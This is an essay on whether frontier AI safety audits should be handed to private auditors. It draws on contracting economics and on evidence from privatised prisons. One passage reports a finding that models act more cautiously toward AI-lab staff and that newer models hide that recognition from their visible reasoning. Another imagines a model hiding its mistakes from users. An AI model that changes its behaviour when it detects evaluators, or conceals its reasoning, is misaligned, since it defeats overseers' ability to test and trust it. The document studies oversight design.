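# When should safety oversight of frontier AI be delegated to private auditors?

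## What a private auditor of frontier AI would be asked to do

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, trained by a small number of companies called frontier developers. Such a model may be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, or it may act against the wishes of the people running it. The developer is best placed to detect these dangers, but it also earns its money by releasing the model. A government that wants somebody else to check can choose among three arrangements. In a public arrangement, the government's own staff do the work. In a private arrangement, the government leaves it to private auditors, which are organisations outside government, for-profit or non-profit, that check another organisation's safety and report on it. In a hybrid arrangement, private auditors do the work while a public body licenses them, assigns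 them to developers, pays them, re-checks their results or punishes bad work.

American lawmakers and companies leaned towards private auditors during 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot. Under it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or systems. In early December six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for those auditors to finish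 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Lawmakers and companies have little experience to guide them. As late as September, Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) described AI safety claims as resting entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had picked.

An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit checks an organisation's claims, records and practices against a standard, and it may include evaluations. A developer could do well on every evaluation and still fail an audit, for instance by storing its model where a thief could copy it. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to look at the whole company, including the models it uses only internally. However,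 Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. For now, auditors have to supply much of the standard themselves.

### One assessment, from engagement to report

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten weeks and hires an auditor to check the claim that the model, with its safeguards on, would be of little use to someone trying to break into a company's computers. A court could easily enforce some of their contract, such as a requirement to run an agreed test two hundred times, because it could verify whether the auditor had done so. Other parts of good auditing are non-contractible, meaning no contract can specify them well enough for a court or regulator to enforce them.

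| Step | What a contract can fix | What a contract cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model version, list of risks, fee, deadline | Whether the auditor speaks up about a danger outside the list |
| Access | Documents, model versions, number of interviews, days on site | How frankly staff answer, and whether the auditor asks for the record that nobody listed |
| Tests | Named tests, number of runs, staff hours, computing budget | How hard the auditor tries to bring out a dangerous ability, and whether it pursues an odd result |
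| Internal records | Which records the auditor must read | Whether it notices what is missing or misleading in them |
| Judgement | A verdict on each claim, a grading scale, written reasons | How candidly it judges the developer's safety argument |
| Publication | Who may redact or veto, the date, notice of any redactions | Emphasis, and how easily a reader can find the bad news |

An audit's scope depends largely on how the law or contract is drafted, and the drafting can go badly wrong. A 2021 New York City law required employers to commission audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The December pledge is too broad. Its signatories will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", in the White House wording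 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and that could mean almost anything. Under a narrow contract, an auditor might notice in the third week that the model hides its own mistakes from users, an important problem that nobody hired it to look for. Someone must then decide whether the auditor may keep investigating. Economists call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control rights", and here the developer will probably hold them, since it owns the model and the computers that run it.

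The more access an auditor has, the less it must rely on the developer's own account. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest it could rule out any significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. A contract can name a level and list the documents and interviews the auditor will get. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors need access to people above all. But it is hard to specify in a contract what an interview must cover. Staff can answer every question truthfully without volunteering anything, and an auditor with a deadline might not press them for more.

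Working inside the company should help auditors with that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. But Chiodo worries that auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards says the arrangement is likely to lead to "cultural capture".

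It is easier to specify in a contract how much testing an auditor must do than how good the testing must be. Suppose the contract requires a hacking test with two hundred runs and six hundred staff hours. One auditor gives the model a plain instruction, watches it refuse or fail two hundred times, and truthfully reports the failures. Another rewrites the instruction, gives the model better tools, breaks the attack into harmless-looking pieces and lets each attempt run for longer. Both have met the contract. Researchers call the second auditor's work elicitation, and its quality depends on ideas that come to the auditor during the job. The developer could require more detail, such as at least five different ways of getting round the safeguards, but an auditor short of ideas or money could supply five weak ones, and a judge would struggle to tell them from good ones.

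Odd results raise the same difficulty. In August Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they appear to be dealing with. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but the models gave more cautious answers to employees of AI labs, and newer models no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person. So a clean test result may partly reflect who seemed to be asking. An auditor that sees a few runs in which the model is strangely careful has to decide whether to spend a week investigating, which the contract will not have budgeted for. Even without this problem, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and metrics instead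 of validating the company's. That seems right when models change this fast, but it also means that the contract governs less of the auditor's work.

METR read internal records in the spring when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic gave METR the wording, and METR saw that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at zero would have given the same answer. Five employees had at first chosen a different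 answer. Anthropic went back to them and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. A contract could have required METR to read the survey, but it is hard to imagine a clause that would have required it to question the lowest answer option.

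METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. Its own evaluations persuaded it, as did months of public use without a credible report of such automation. A more lenient reviewer could truthfully have published only the agreement about risk. METR also graded the flaws it found, reserving "critical" for any severe enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion, and rated none critical. Yet it added that without the outside evidence it would probably have demanded much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A contract can prescribe such a scale, but the grade still depends on what else the reviewer knows and how much benefit of the doubt it gives.

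A court can decide afterwards whether an auditor judged a bridge properly, because expert witnesses can testify to what a competent engineer would have done. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would work for frontier AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

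A contract can make the most difference at publication, and terms have varied even between one developer and one reviewer. Anthropic could redact or veto METR's spring review but did neither. It kept both rights over the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call that review "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on Anthropic's internal report. The terms in METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), mention a right to redact non-public information. They also let METR disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It is harder for a contract to control what a review emphasizes. The November review opens by agreeing that catastrophic risks were low and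 adds, in the same sentence, that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could have put the second point in a late appendix without breaking any of those terms.

### Shirking and lenient reporting

When an auditor misses or omits something it should have reported, the cause may be shirking, which means saving money by looking less hard than it should. Suppose an auditor is paid $1 million, and a thorough attack on the safeguards would cost it $600,000 in staff time, while a perfunctory one would cost $150,000 (the figures are invented). If nobody can tell the two apart, the auditor keeps an extra $450,000 by doing the perfunctory job, whether or not it cares what the developer thinks of it.

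An auditor can also report leniently, making its findings sound better than they were to please whoever hires it. A lenient auditor might spend the whole $600,000, find a way around the safeguards, and call it a minor issue because the developer will need an auditor for another model in the spring.

Leniency and shirking need different remedies. If a public body chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor no longer has a commercial reason to please the developer. But an auditor on a flat fee still keeps whatever it does not spend, so it is as tempted to shirk as before. Minimum staff hours, or repayment of actual testing costs, discourage shirking but do not stop an auditor from softening bad news it has found. A back-check, in which someone else inspects the same subject to test the first auditor's accuracy, can expose both problems. To tell them apart, the second inspector will want the first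 auditor's working papers. A flaw that appears in the papers but not in the report suggests leniency. If the flaw is missing from both, the auditor may have shirked, or it may have worked hard and missed it, which will happen fairly often with methods this immature.

An auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason not to look where problems are likely, because it then has no bad findings to soften. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Anthropic itself lists independence among the things evaluators need, and would rule out anyone who holds equity in the company.

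Using government auditors may only change whom the auditor wants to please. Government staff do not depend on the developer for their next contract, but they answer to superiors. Staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, have been reporting informally to the White House, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the resulting concern about the centre's independence.

### Five questions for every case

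Governments have handed prisons, pollution inspection and much else to private firms, and have let other firms judge bonds, aircraft and company accounts. These cases can be compared with one another and with AI on five questions.

1. Who chooses the auditor? Under the leading American proposals the developer typically would, as AI Frontiers objects. Auditors then compete to be chosen, and a name for severity may cost them work.

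2. Who pays? An arrangement in which the audited party both chooses and pays is called auditee-pays. Choice and payment can come apart, for example if developers pay into a fund and a public body assigns the auditors by lot. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, finds the financing of a proposed American oversight body still undefined, along with whether developers would have to give it access at all.

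3. Who re-checks? Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A re-checker needs much the same access as the first auditor, so every back-check means showing the developer's secrets to more people.

4. What does a bad auditor lose? It might lose a client, a licence or a lawsuit. The loss has to outweigh the gain after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. If shirking saves $450,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $4.5 million before shirking stops paying. Reputation is a weak penalty where the failure in question is a rare disaster, because an auditor can do poor work for years before one happens.

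5. How much of the quality can a contract specify? Where the answer is nearly all of it, the other four questions matter less, because anyone can compare the work with the contract. Where much of it escapes the contract, as with elicitation and candour here, the result depends on what the auditor wants to do when nobody can make it do more, and this is the case that the economic theory of contracting out addresses. The answer can change over time. If researchers come to agree on how to bring out a particular dangerous ability, a contract can require that method by name, and a court can tell whether the auditor used it.

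## A model of contracting out when quality cannot be written down

Governments hire private firms to collect rubbish and build weapons, but they run their own armies and foreign ministries. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model when a government should provide a service itself and when it should contract it out. If contracts could cover everything, they argue, the choice would not matter, because the government would write the same instructions for an employee as for a contractor and a court would enforce them either way. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, makes the same point about ownership in general, arguing that an owner has special power only over what the contract leaves out.

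### Two kinds of effort

In the model, a manager runs a facility that serves the public. Hart and colleagues mostly have a prison in mind, but it could be a testing laboratory. The manager is either a government employee or a private contractor who owns the facility. A contract fixes a basic service and a price, and the manager can then put effort into two things that the contract does not mention:

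- Effort e goes into finding cheaper ways to do the job. It saves c(e) in costs and lowers the quality of the service by b(e).
- Effort i goes into improving the service. The improvement is worth β(i), after subtracting any extra running costs.

All of these are amounts of money, and each unit of effort costs the manager one unit. Hart calls this kind of effort "quality-shading" because the manager saves money without breaching the contract, for instance by hiring cheaper guards. An AI auditor could do the same by reusing last year's attacks on this year's model.

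Both sides can see the manager's effort and its results, but neither side could prove them to a court. They therefore cannot write either into a contract in advance, although they can bargain over the results afterwards.

Society gains c(e) − b(e) + β(i) from the manager's ideas and gives up e + i in effort. Ideally, the manager would increase each kind of effort until the last unit produced exactly one unit of benefit. This means c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1, where c′ is the saving from the last unit of effort, b′ is the damage and β′ is the improvement.

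### Who has to agree to a change

The facility's owner holds the residual control rights and so decides whether to adopt an idea that the contract did not foresee. Once the manager has ideas, the two sides renegotiate. Each gets what it would have received if the talks had failed, plus half of any gain from reaching a deal.

A private contractor can cut costs without anyone's approval and keeps the whole saving. The government will not pay for a quality improvement it never agreed to buy, so the two sides bargain over its value, β(i), and the contractor gets half. Apart from the fixed price and basic costs, the contractor's payoff is c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i. The payoff excludes the damage b(e) because the public bears all of it.

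An employee needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government will weigh the damage before it agrees to a saving, so the two sides bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i). But the employee is in a weaker position than the contractor, because once an idea is known inside the organisation, the government could hire someone else to carry out part of it. Hart and colleagues write λ for the share of the gains that can't be achieved without the employee. The employee can bargain only over that share and gets half of it, so their payoff is (λ/2)(c(e) − b(e) + β(i)) − e − i.

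Each manager stops where the last unit of effort no longer pays:

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Government employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The contractor cuts costs too much because it ignores the damage to quality, and it improves quality too little because it gets only half the benefit. The employee does too little of both. The employee also puts less into improving quality than the contractor, unless λ is 1, meaning nobody else could carry out any of the employee's ideas. Private provision is therefore always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

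Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is better when cost cutting does little damage, as with rubbish collection. It is also better when there is little scope to cut costs and employees have weak incentives. Public provision is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or λ is close to 1.

### A worked example

Let c = 4√e, b = ke and β = 4√i, where k is between 0 and 1 and is the damage done by each unit of effort to save money. These functions are invented. Suppose also that λ = 1, the most favourable case for public provision.

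The contractor raises cost-cutting effort until c′ = 2/√e falls to 1, at e = 4, which saves 8 and does damage of 4k. It raises effort on quality until half of β′, or 1/√i, falls to 1, at i = 1, which produces an improvement worth 4. Subtracting the damage and the two efforts from these gains gives a private surplus of 8 − 4k − 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 − 4k.

The employee stops cutting costs when half of (2/√e − k) equals 1, so √e = 2/(2 + k). This effort saves 8/(2 + k). Subtracting the damage and the effort, which total 4(1 + k)/(2 + k)², leaves a net gain of (12 + 4k)/(2 + k)². Since λ = 1, the employee puts as much effort into quality as the contractor and adds the same 3 to the surplus. Public surplus is therefore 3 + (12 + 4k)/(2 + k)². By the same method, the ideal surplus is 4 + 4/(1 + k).

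| | k = 0.2 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's saving | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Contractor's damage | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Employee's saving | 3.64 | 2.86 |
| Employee's damage | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| **Private surplus** | **6.20** | **3.80** |
| **Public surplus** | **5.64** | **4.94** |
| Ideal surplus | 7.33 | 6.22 |

The two arrangements tie at k = √2 − 1 (about 0.414), and public provision is better above that. The contractor cuts as much at k = 0.8 as at k = 0.2, even though the damage is four times as large. The employee, by contrast, cuts too little, finding little more than half of the 6.67 that an ideal manager would save at k = 0.2.

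The result is very sensitive to λ. If the government could get half the value of the employee's ideas without the employee (λ = 0.5), private provision would be better until k reached about 0.99. The case for public provision therefore depends on whether public employees would have good reason to improve anything, as well as on the harm done by cost cutting.

### What k might be for an AI auditor

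For an AI auditor, k is the harm done by effort to make the audit cheaper. It is presumably close to zero when the auditor automates an agreed test, but it could be very high when the auditor spends less on elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

Suppose the invented auditor saves $450,000 by making only a perfunctory attack on a model's safeguards, and this raises the chance of missing a serious flaw by one percentage point. The expected harm equals the saving if a missed flaw would cost the public $45 million, and is about 22 times the saving if it would cost $1 billion.

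Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail, for example if a prison did not train its guards, and say that such a case would be easy to analyse. In the example, the assumption fails when k is above 1. At k = 1.5, private surplus is 1 and public surplus is about 4.47. Nobody has measured k for AI audits, and someone who thinks that current models are mostly harmless, or that other safeguards would catch what an auditor missed, should put it much lower. But a low k seems hard to defend for elicitation on a model that might be dangerous.

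There is still a case for private auditors, because audit methods are immature and better ones would be very valuable. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because innovation is also very important there and the government can limit the damage from cost cutting by setting precise performance requirements. AI auditing has the same need for innovation, but nobody can yet write precise requirements for it.

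Foreign policy may be a closer comparison in one way. Hart and colleagues would keep it in-house because nobody can predict what a diplomat will have to do, and a government would have to pay a private foreign ministry to change course. The dangers worth testing for in AI also change often. A government could give its own testers new instructions, but it would have to renegotiate a long contract with private ones.

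The value of λ for government testers is unclear. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Such scarce staff are hard to replace, which raises λ. But once a tester has written down a good way of getting round a safeguard, colleagues can use it without the tester's help, which lowers λ.

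### Competition, corruption and patronage

Hart and colleagues say that competition is perhaps the most important omission from their model. Suppose customers buy a service themselves, can judge its quality and can choose among many suppliers. A supplier that lowers quality then has to lower its price, and one that improves quality can charge more, so private provision is ideal. They think this makes a strong case for letting parents choose schools with public vouchers. The case is weaker for hospitals, since patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. AI audits look more like hospital care, because someone reading an audit report cannot see which tests the auditor decided not to run.

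If the government is the buyer, it can replace a bad contractor, but it could also replace the managers of a public facility. Hart and colleagues therefore do not count the ability to replace contractors as a clear advantage of private provision.

The basic model also assumes that officials want what is best for society. A politician who takes bribes and can choose who gets the work will instead always privatise, even when this is wasteful. A private contractor can expect half the total surplus once the contract is signed, so rival firms will offer bribes up to that amount. A would-be public manager will offer nothing, because the government could replace them before they had a contract. Lazy officials also strengthen the case against contracting out, because they write bad contracts and then fail to enforce them.

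Patronage has the opposite effect, because a politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs or above-market wages will keep too much work in-house. Which of the two is worse depends on the government. In AI, officials could hand out valuable licences under a licensing scheme for private auditors, or jobs at a public testing agency.

### Paying only for what can be measured

Paying auditors for results may reduce shirking, but it can also draw their effort away from work that is not measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this can happen. Suppose a school pays its teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing, which the tests do not measure.

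In their model, a builder remodelling a house divides their attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and care over details, which the owner cannot. The job is worthless without some care. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If the owner pays any bonus for speed, the builder puts all their attention into speed and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage, the builder does not mind how to divide their attention, so they follow the owner's wishes. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though speed is valuable and measurable.

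The assumptions are strong. Some bonus may be harmless, or even useful, if doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. For example, running many standard tests may help an auditor decide what to investigate further. But the warning seems right for AI audits. An auditor paid for each test has a reason to run thousands of easy ones. If it gets a bonus for each flaw it finds, it will look for flaws that are quick to find and count, and may never investigate an odd result that would take a week to understand.

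A flat fee to a firm differs from a fixed wage, however, because the firm's owner keeps any unspent budget and a salaried tester does not. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that employers respond to such problems by hiring staff. Electronics companies sold some of their products through employees and some through independent agents, and the best predictor that they would use employees was difficulty measuring each person's sales.

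Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For AI, one firm could run agreed tests at a price per run while salaried investigators did the open-ended work. But separating tasks may weaken some incentives. In Hart's later model of public-private partnerships, a builder who will not run the finished prison has no reason to make it easier to run. Similarly, someone who only designs tests might not care whether others can use them. Hart finds that separate contracts work best if the government can specify the building well but not the service, and a single contract works best in the reverse case. Elicitation is hard to specify at both stages, so his result does not settle whether to separate the tasks for AI.

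Employers can also discourage neglect of a job by limiting what else their staff do. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such limits should be strictest where the main job is hardest to measure. This is a good reason to stop AI auditors from selling other services to developers, even ones that create no direct conflict of interest. Those services would compete for staff attention with the most valuable audit work, which can't be rewarded because its quality can't be measured.

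### Why a non-profit might cut fewer corners

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that even a selfish person can have reason to found an organisation whose profits they cannot take home. Customers will pay more if they expect better quality, and giving up the profits makes a promise of quality believable.

The head of a non-profit can still spend a surplus on better offices or longer holidays, but most people value such perks at less than they cost. Suppose the head of a non-profit auditor values a dollar's worth of perks at 40 cents. A perfunctory audit that saves $450,000 is then worth $180,000 to them. If the damage to their reputation and conscience would feel like losing $250,000, they will do the thorough audit. The owner of a for-profit firm with the same scruples would gain $200,000 by doing the perfunctory one (these figures are invented).

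So non-profit status can raise quality even if the people who choose it are no more altruistic than anyone else. They still need some dislike of doing bad work, or some fear for their reputation, because the ban on taking profits only makes shirking less rewarding. It also has to be hard to convert the organisation into a for-profit company later and take the money.

Glaeser and Shleifer argue that donations strengthen the effect, because the more an organisation already spends on perks, the less its head gains from another dollar saved. They also mention the Gemological Institute of America, a non-profit that certifies diamonds, which is similar to auditing. They presume that it is a non-profit partly to assure buyers that sellers could not easily corrupt it.

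For-profit firms can sometimes earn trust in other ways. Glaeser and Shleifer name reputation and competition, and *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) gives the example of Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that have widened access to capital in developing countries. But lenders' customers can see whether they received a loan, while the public has no such direct check on an AI audit, so the case for non-profits is stronger in AI auditing. Most private organisations that evaluate frontier AI are non-profits, as Brundage and colleagues note, although AI companies provide some of the field's funding.

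### Where the model fits AI auditing badly

The model can apply to a government that regulates a private service without buying it. Hart and colleagues point out that any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, which would include the terms of an auditor's licence. Other differences between the model and AI auditing are more serious.

The model assumes that the government can see the damage from a cost cut, even though it could not prove that damage in court, so an employee has to take the damage into account. But an official who does not understand elicitation might approve a harmful saving because it looks harmless. Schmitz (2023), in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, criticises the literature that followed Hart and colleagues for assuming that both sides have the same information. He finds that when they do not, bargaining can produce a wasteful outcome, and the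 kind of waste depends on who owns the facility. A government would therefore need to employ some experts even if it only wanted to supervise other testers well.

Ownership is also more complicated for AI than for prisons. A government that owns a prison controls the building and everything in it, but when a government employs AI testers, the developer still owns the model. Public testers who refused to cut corners could still be unable to see a record they needed, unless the law gave them a right to it.

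The biggest difference is who the buyer is. In the model, the government buys the service on the public's behalf, so it wants good quality and will pay for improvements. Under auditee-pays, the developer is the buyer. Most of the harm from a missed danger may fall on other people, and the developer may prefer that the danger not be found before a release.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the developer would pay nothing for a better audit. The auditor then has no reason to work on improvements, and private surplus in the worked example falls from 7 − 4k to 4 − 4k, which is below public surplus at every value of k. Even at k = 0.2, where private provision was previously better, private surplus is now 3.20 and public surplus is 5.64. Real developers want to know about some flaws, especially those that would drive away customers, so private surplus probably lies between the two cases. But the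 result suggests that the usual argument for private provision, that firms innovate more, depends heavily on a buyer who wants the innovation.

Competition can make this worse. Hart and colleagues reject the idea of letting convicts choose their own prison, because prisons would compete by tolerating gangs and drugs and perhaps by making escape easy. A developer choosing its auditor has a similar conflict of interest. AI Frontiers predicts that competition among auditors will make them lax for this reason, as critics say happened with credit-rating agencies.

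The model also leaves out lenient reporting, because its manager delivers a service and never has to judge the person who pays. An auditor can soften its conclusions without extra effort, however much or little it spends on e and i. Some economic models of inspection come closer to an auditor's position, because they include an authority that hires a supervisor to watch someone else. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises a finding from that work that when the authority cannot credibly promise to inspect, hiring a separately rewarded supervisor can make the threat of inspection believable again, but the supervisor and the supervised may then collude.

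Collusion need not involve money. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to soften their findings because they need the developer's cooperation to access its next model. A salaried auditor at a non-profit funded entirely by the public would still feel that pressure if the developer could decide who gets access.

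## What happened when prisons were contracted out

The theory of contracting out predicts that private prisons will be cheaper than public ones, and that their quality could be better or worse. Hart and colleagues applied it to American prisons in 1997, when private companies held about 3% of the country's prisoners and charged perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public prisons cost. Lower wages explained most of the gap, since public guards earned about 15% more than private ones and labour makes up about two-thirds of the cost of running a prison.

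### What the contracts covered and missed

A good prison contract could cover a lot. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for them, and its food standards covered even calories and the time between meals. Nashville's 1990 contract with the Corrections Corporation of America (CCA) required the company to win accreditation within two years. It also put three government employees permanently on site to monitor the company and review disciplinary reports.

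Hart and colleagues found the most important gaps in two areas, the use of force and the quality of guards. The association's standard allowed force only as a last resort, which left guards to judge when they had reached that point. New guards needed 120 hours of training, but the standards specified little beyond the topics. An operator could fill the hours with poor lectures, much as an AI auditor could fill its contracted staff hours with weak attacks on a model.

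The evidence that these gaps did harm was thin. Over 15 months, a CCA prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The CCA prison also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6 at the state prisons. The state's evaluators gave these figures little weight because the prisons may have recorded incidents differently. The evaluators rated all three prisons highly.

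An immigration detention centre in New Jersey did much worse. Its operator, ESMOR, won the contract by underbidding a rival, which it could do partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers ESMOR should hire, but the company could comply by hiring people who had guarded goods in warehouses. It broke the contract's training requirements. When a riot started in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Government officials had been working on the premises, but ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with them. It had also encouraged the immigration agency to reassign an officer who complained. The agency did not do all it could to enforce the contract.

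Hart and colleagues thought that the harm from cutting costs in prisons might be about as large as the savings, and that there was little room to improve quality. In their model, these conditions favour public prisons. But they claimed only a "plausible theoretical case" against privatisation, because nobody had systematic evidence on quality. They were more confident in the case against privatising maximum-security prisons, where guards often keep order by threatening force and a contract can't specify exactly when force is justified.

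### Longer stays in Mississippi

Better evidence came later from Mississippi, which paid private prisons a daily fee for each occupied bed, so an operator earned more the longer an inmate stayed. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) studied 26,593 prison terms that began between 1996 and 2004. Inmates who went to a private prison served about 90 extra days.

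Directly comparing inmates in private and public prisons would have been misleading, because those in private prisons were younger and had longer sentences. But the state filled private beds first, since they were cheaper, and it filled each new private prison within two weeks. An inmate whose sentence overlapped with an opening was therefore more likely to go to a private prison than a similar inmate who arrived at another time. Mukherjee used these openings to estimate the effect of private prison on inmates who went there only because a bed was free. She told the American Economic Association in an interview that this comparison was more credible than Mississippi's inmate records would otherwise have allowed. The estimate could still be biased, because new beds also relieved overcrowding, which could have made officials less eager to release anyone.

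A parole board of five state employees, rather than the prisons, decided when inmates left, and it followed the same process for everyone. But the board considered each inmate's conduct violations, which prison staff recorded. About 46% of inmates in private prisons had at least one violation, compared with 18% in public prisons. After Mukherjee adjusted for differences between the inmates, the gap was 9 to 14 percentage points. Conduct records began only in 2000, after most of the changes in capacity, so this part of the study relies on statistical controls alone and is weaker than the rest.

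Mukherjee does not establish that private staff wrote up inmates to keep beds full. Harsher conditions might have led to more misbehaviour, or public guards might have ignored more of it. The extra days cancelled about 48% of the expected savings from private prisons. For a three-year sentence, a saving of up to $15,000 shrank to about $7,800. The results on reoffending are too imprecise to show whether private prisons raised or lowered it. About a quarter of inmates committed a new felony within three years, and the effect of private prison could have been anything from a fall of 5.7 percentage points to a rise of 9.1.

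Mississippi kept the power to release inmates but relied on private staff for some of the information it used to decide. A government would be in a similar position if it kept the power to block an AI model but depended on a private auditor's report.

### For-profit and non-profit centres in Florida

Florida held young offenders in four kinds of facility: for-profit, non-profit, state-run and county-run. *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities* (Bayer and Pozen, 2005) found that young people released from for-profit facilities reoffended more than those from the other three. Mukherjee puts the difference at 5 to 8% within a year of release. For-profit facilities cost the government less than non-profit ones at first, but Bayer and Pozen calculate that the extra reoffending cancelled the saving in the long run, even counting only the cost of locking people up again.

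This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that people who can't take home the profits have less reason to cut corners. It is also one of the few results that separate private ownership from the profit motive. However, the offenders were not randomly assigned. Bayer and Pozen controlled for factors including criminal history, home zip code and the level of restriction a judge had ordered, but they couldn't control for differences missing from the records, such as whether an offender had a supportive family. *Prison Accountability and Performance Measures* (Volokh, 2014) cites a relatively rigorous study of Florida's state prisons that found no significant difference in reoffending between inmates of public and private prisons. The evidence against for-profit provision is therefore suggestive and may apply mainly to juvenile facilities.

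### Public wardens in private Brazilian prisons

Some Brazilian states tried a hybrid arrangement. The government builds the prison, guards its perimeter, appoints the warden, and pays a company a fixed fee to provide everything else, including internal guards, food, and medical and legal help. Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo argue in *Private Operation with Public Supervision* that a public warden on site can prevent the damage that Hart and colleagues feared, because the warden can refuse to approve the company's payment if quality falls.

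This only moves the problem, since the company could bribe the warden. Cabral and colleagues work out when a warden would refuse. Suppose the company saves C each month by skimping and would hand over a share α of it as a bribe. A warden who accepts faces a chance μ each month that the poor quality becomes public and costs them the job. Let δ be the chance that an honest warden stays in the job for another month, and let w be how much better off the job makes them than their next best option. The warden refuses if

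w ≥ αC(1 − δ)/(δμ).

In an invented example, C is $100,000, α is one half and δ is 0.99. If poor quality has a one in ten chance of being discovered each month, the job must be worth about $5,050 a month more to the warden than the alternative. At a one in a hundred chance, this rises to about $50,500. The government could instead pay the company extra and threaten to cancel its contract, but that would cost twice as much in this example, because the company keeps all the savings from skimping, while the warden would get only half.

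Cabral and colleagues compared six privately run prisons with seven public ones in the state of Paraná from 2001 to 2006. In 2004, the only year with cost data, public prisons cost about 10% more per inmate. Private prisons had fewer deaths, but this difference was only weakly significant with all the controls included. Among prisons for convicted inmates, the private ones also provided more medical appointments, but this difference disappeared when the comparison included detention centres for people awaiting trial.

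The result on escapes is much less convincing. Cabral and colleagues left out one mass escape, organised by an outside gang, as an outlier. Their averages imply that 18 prisoners escaped from the private prisons, 16 of them on that occasion. If the mass escape is included, the raw difference between public and private prisons is far from significant. Leaving out rare disasters seems especially unwise when one purpose of a prison, or of an AI audit, is to prevent them.

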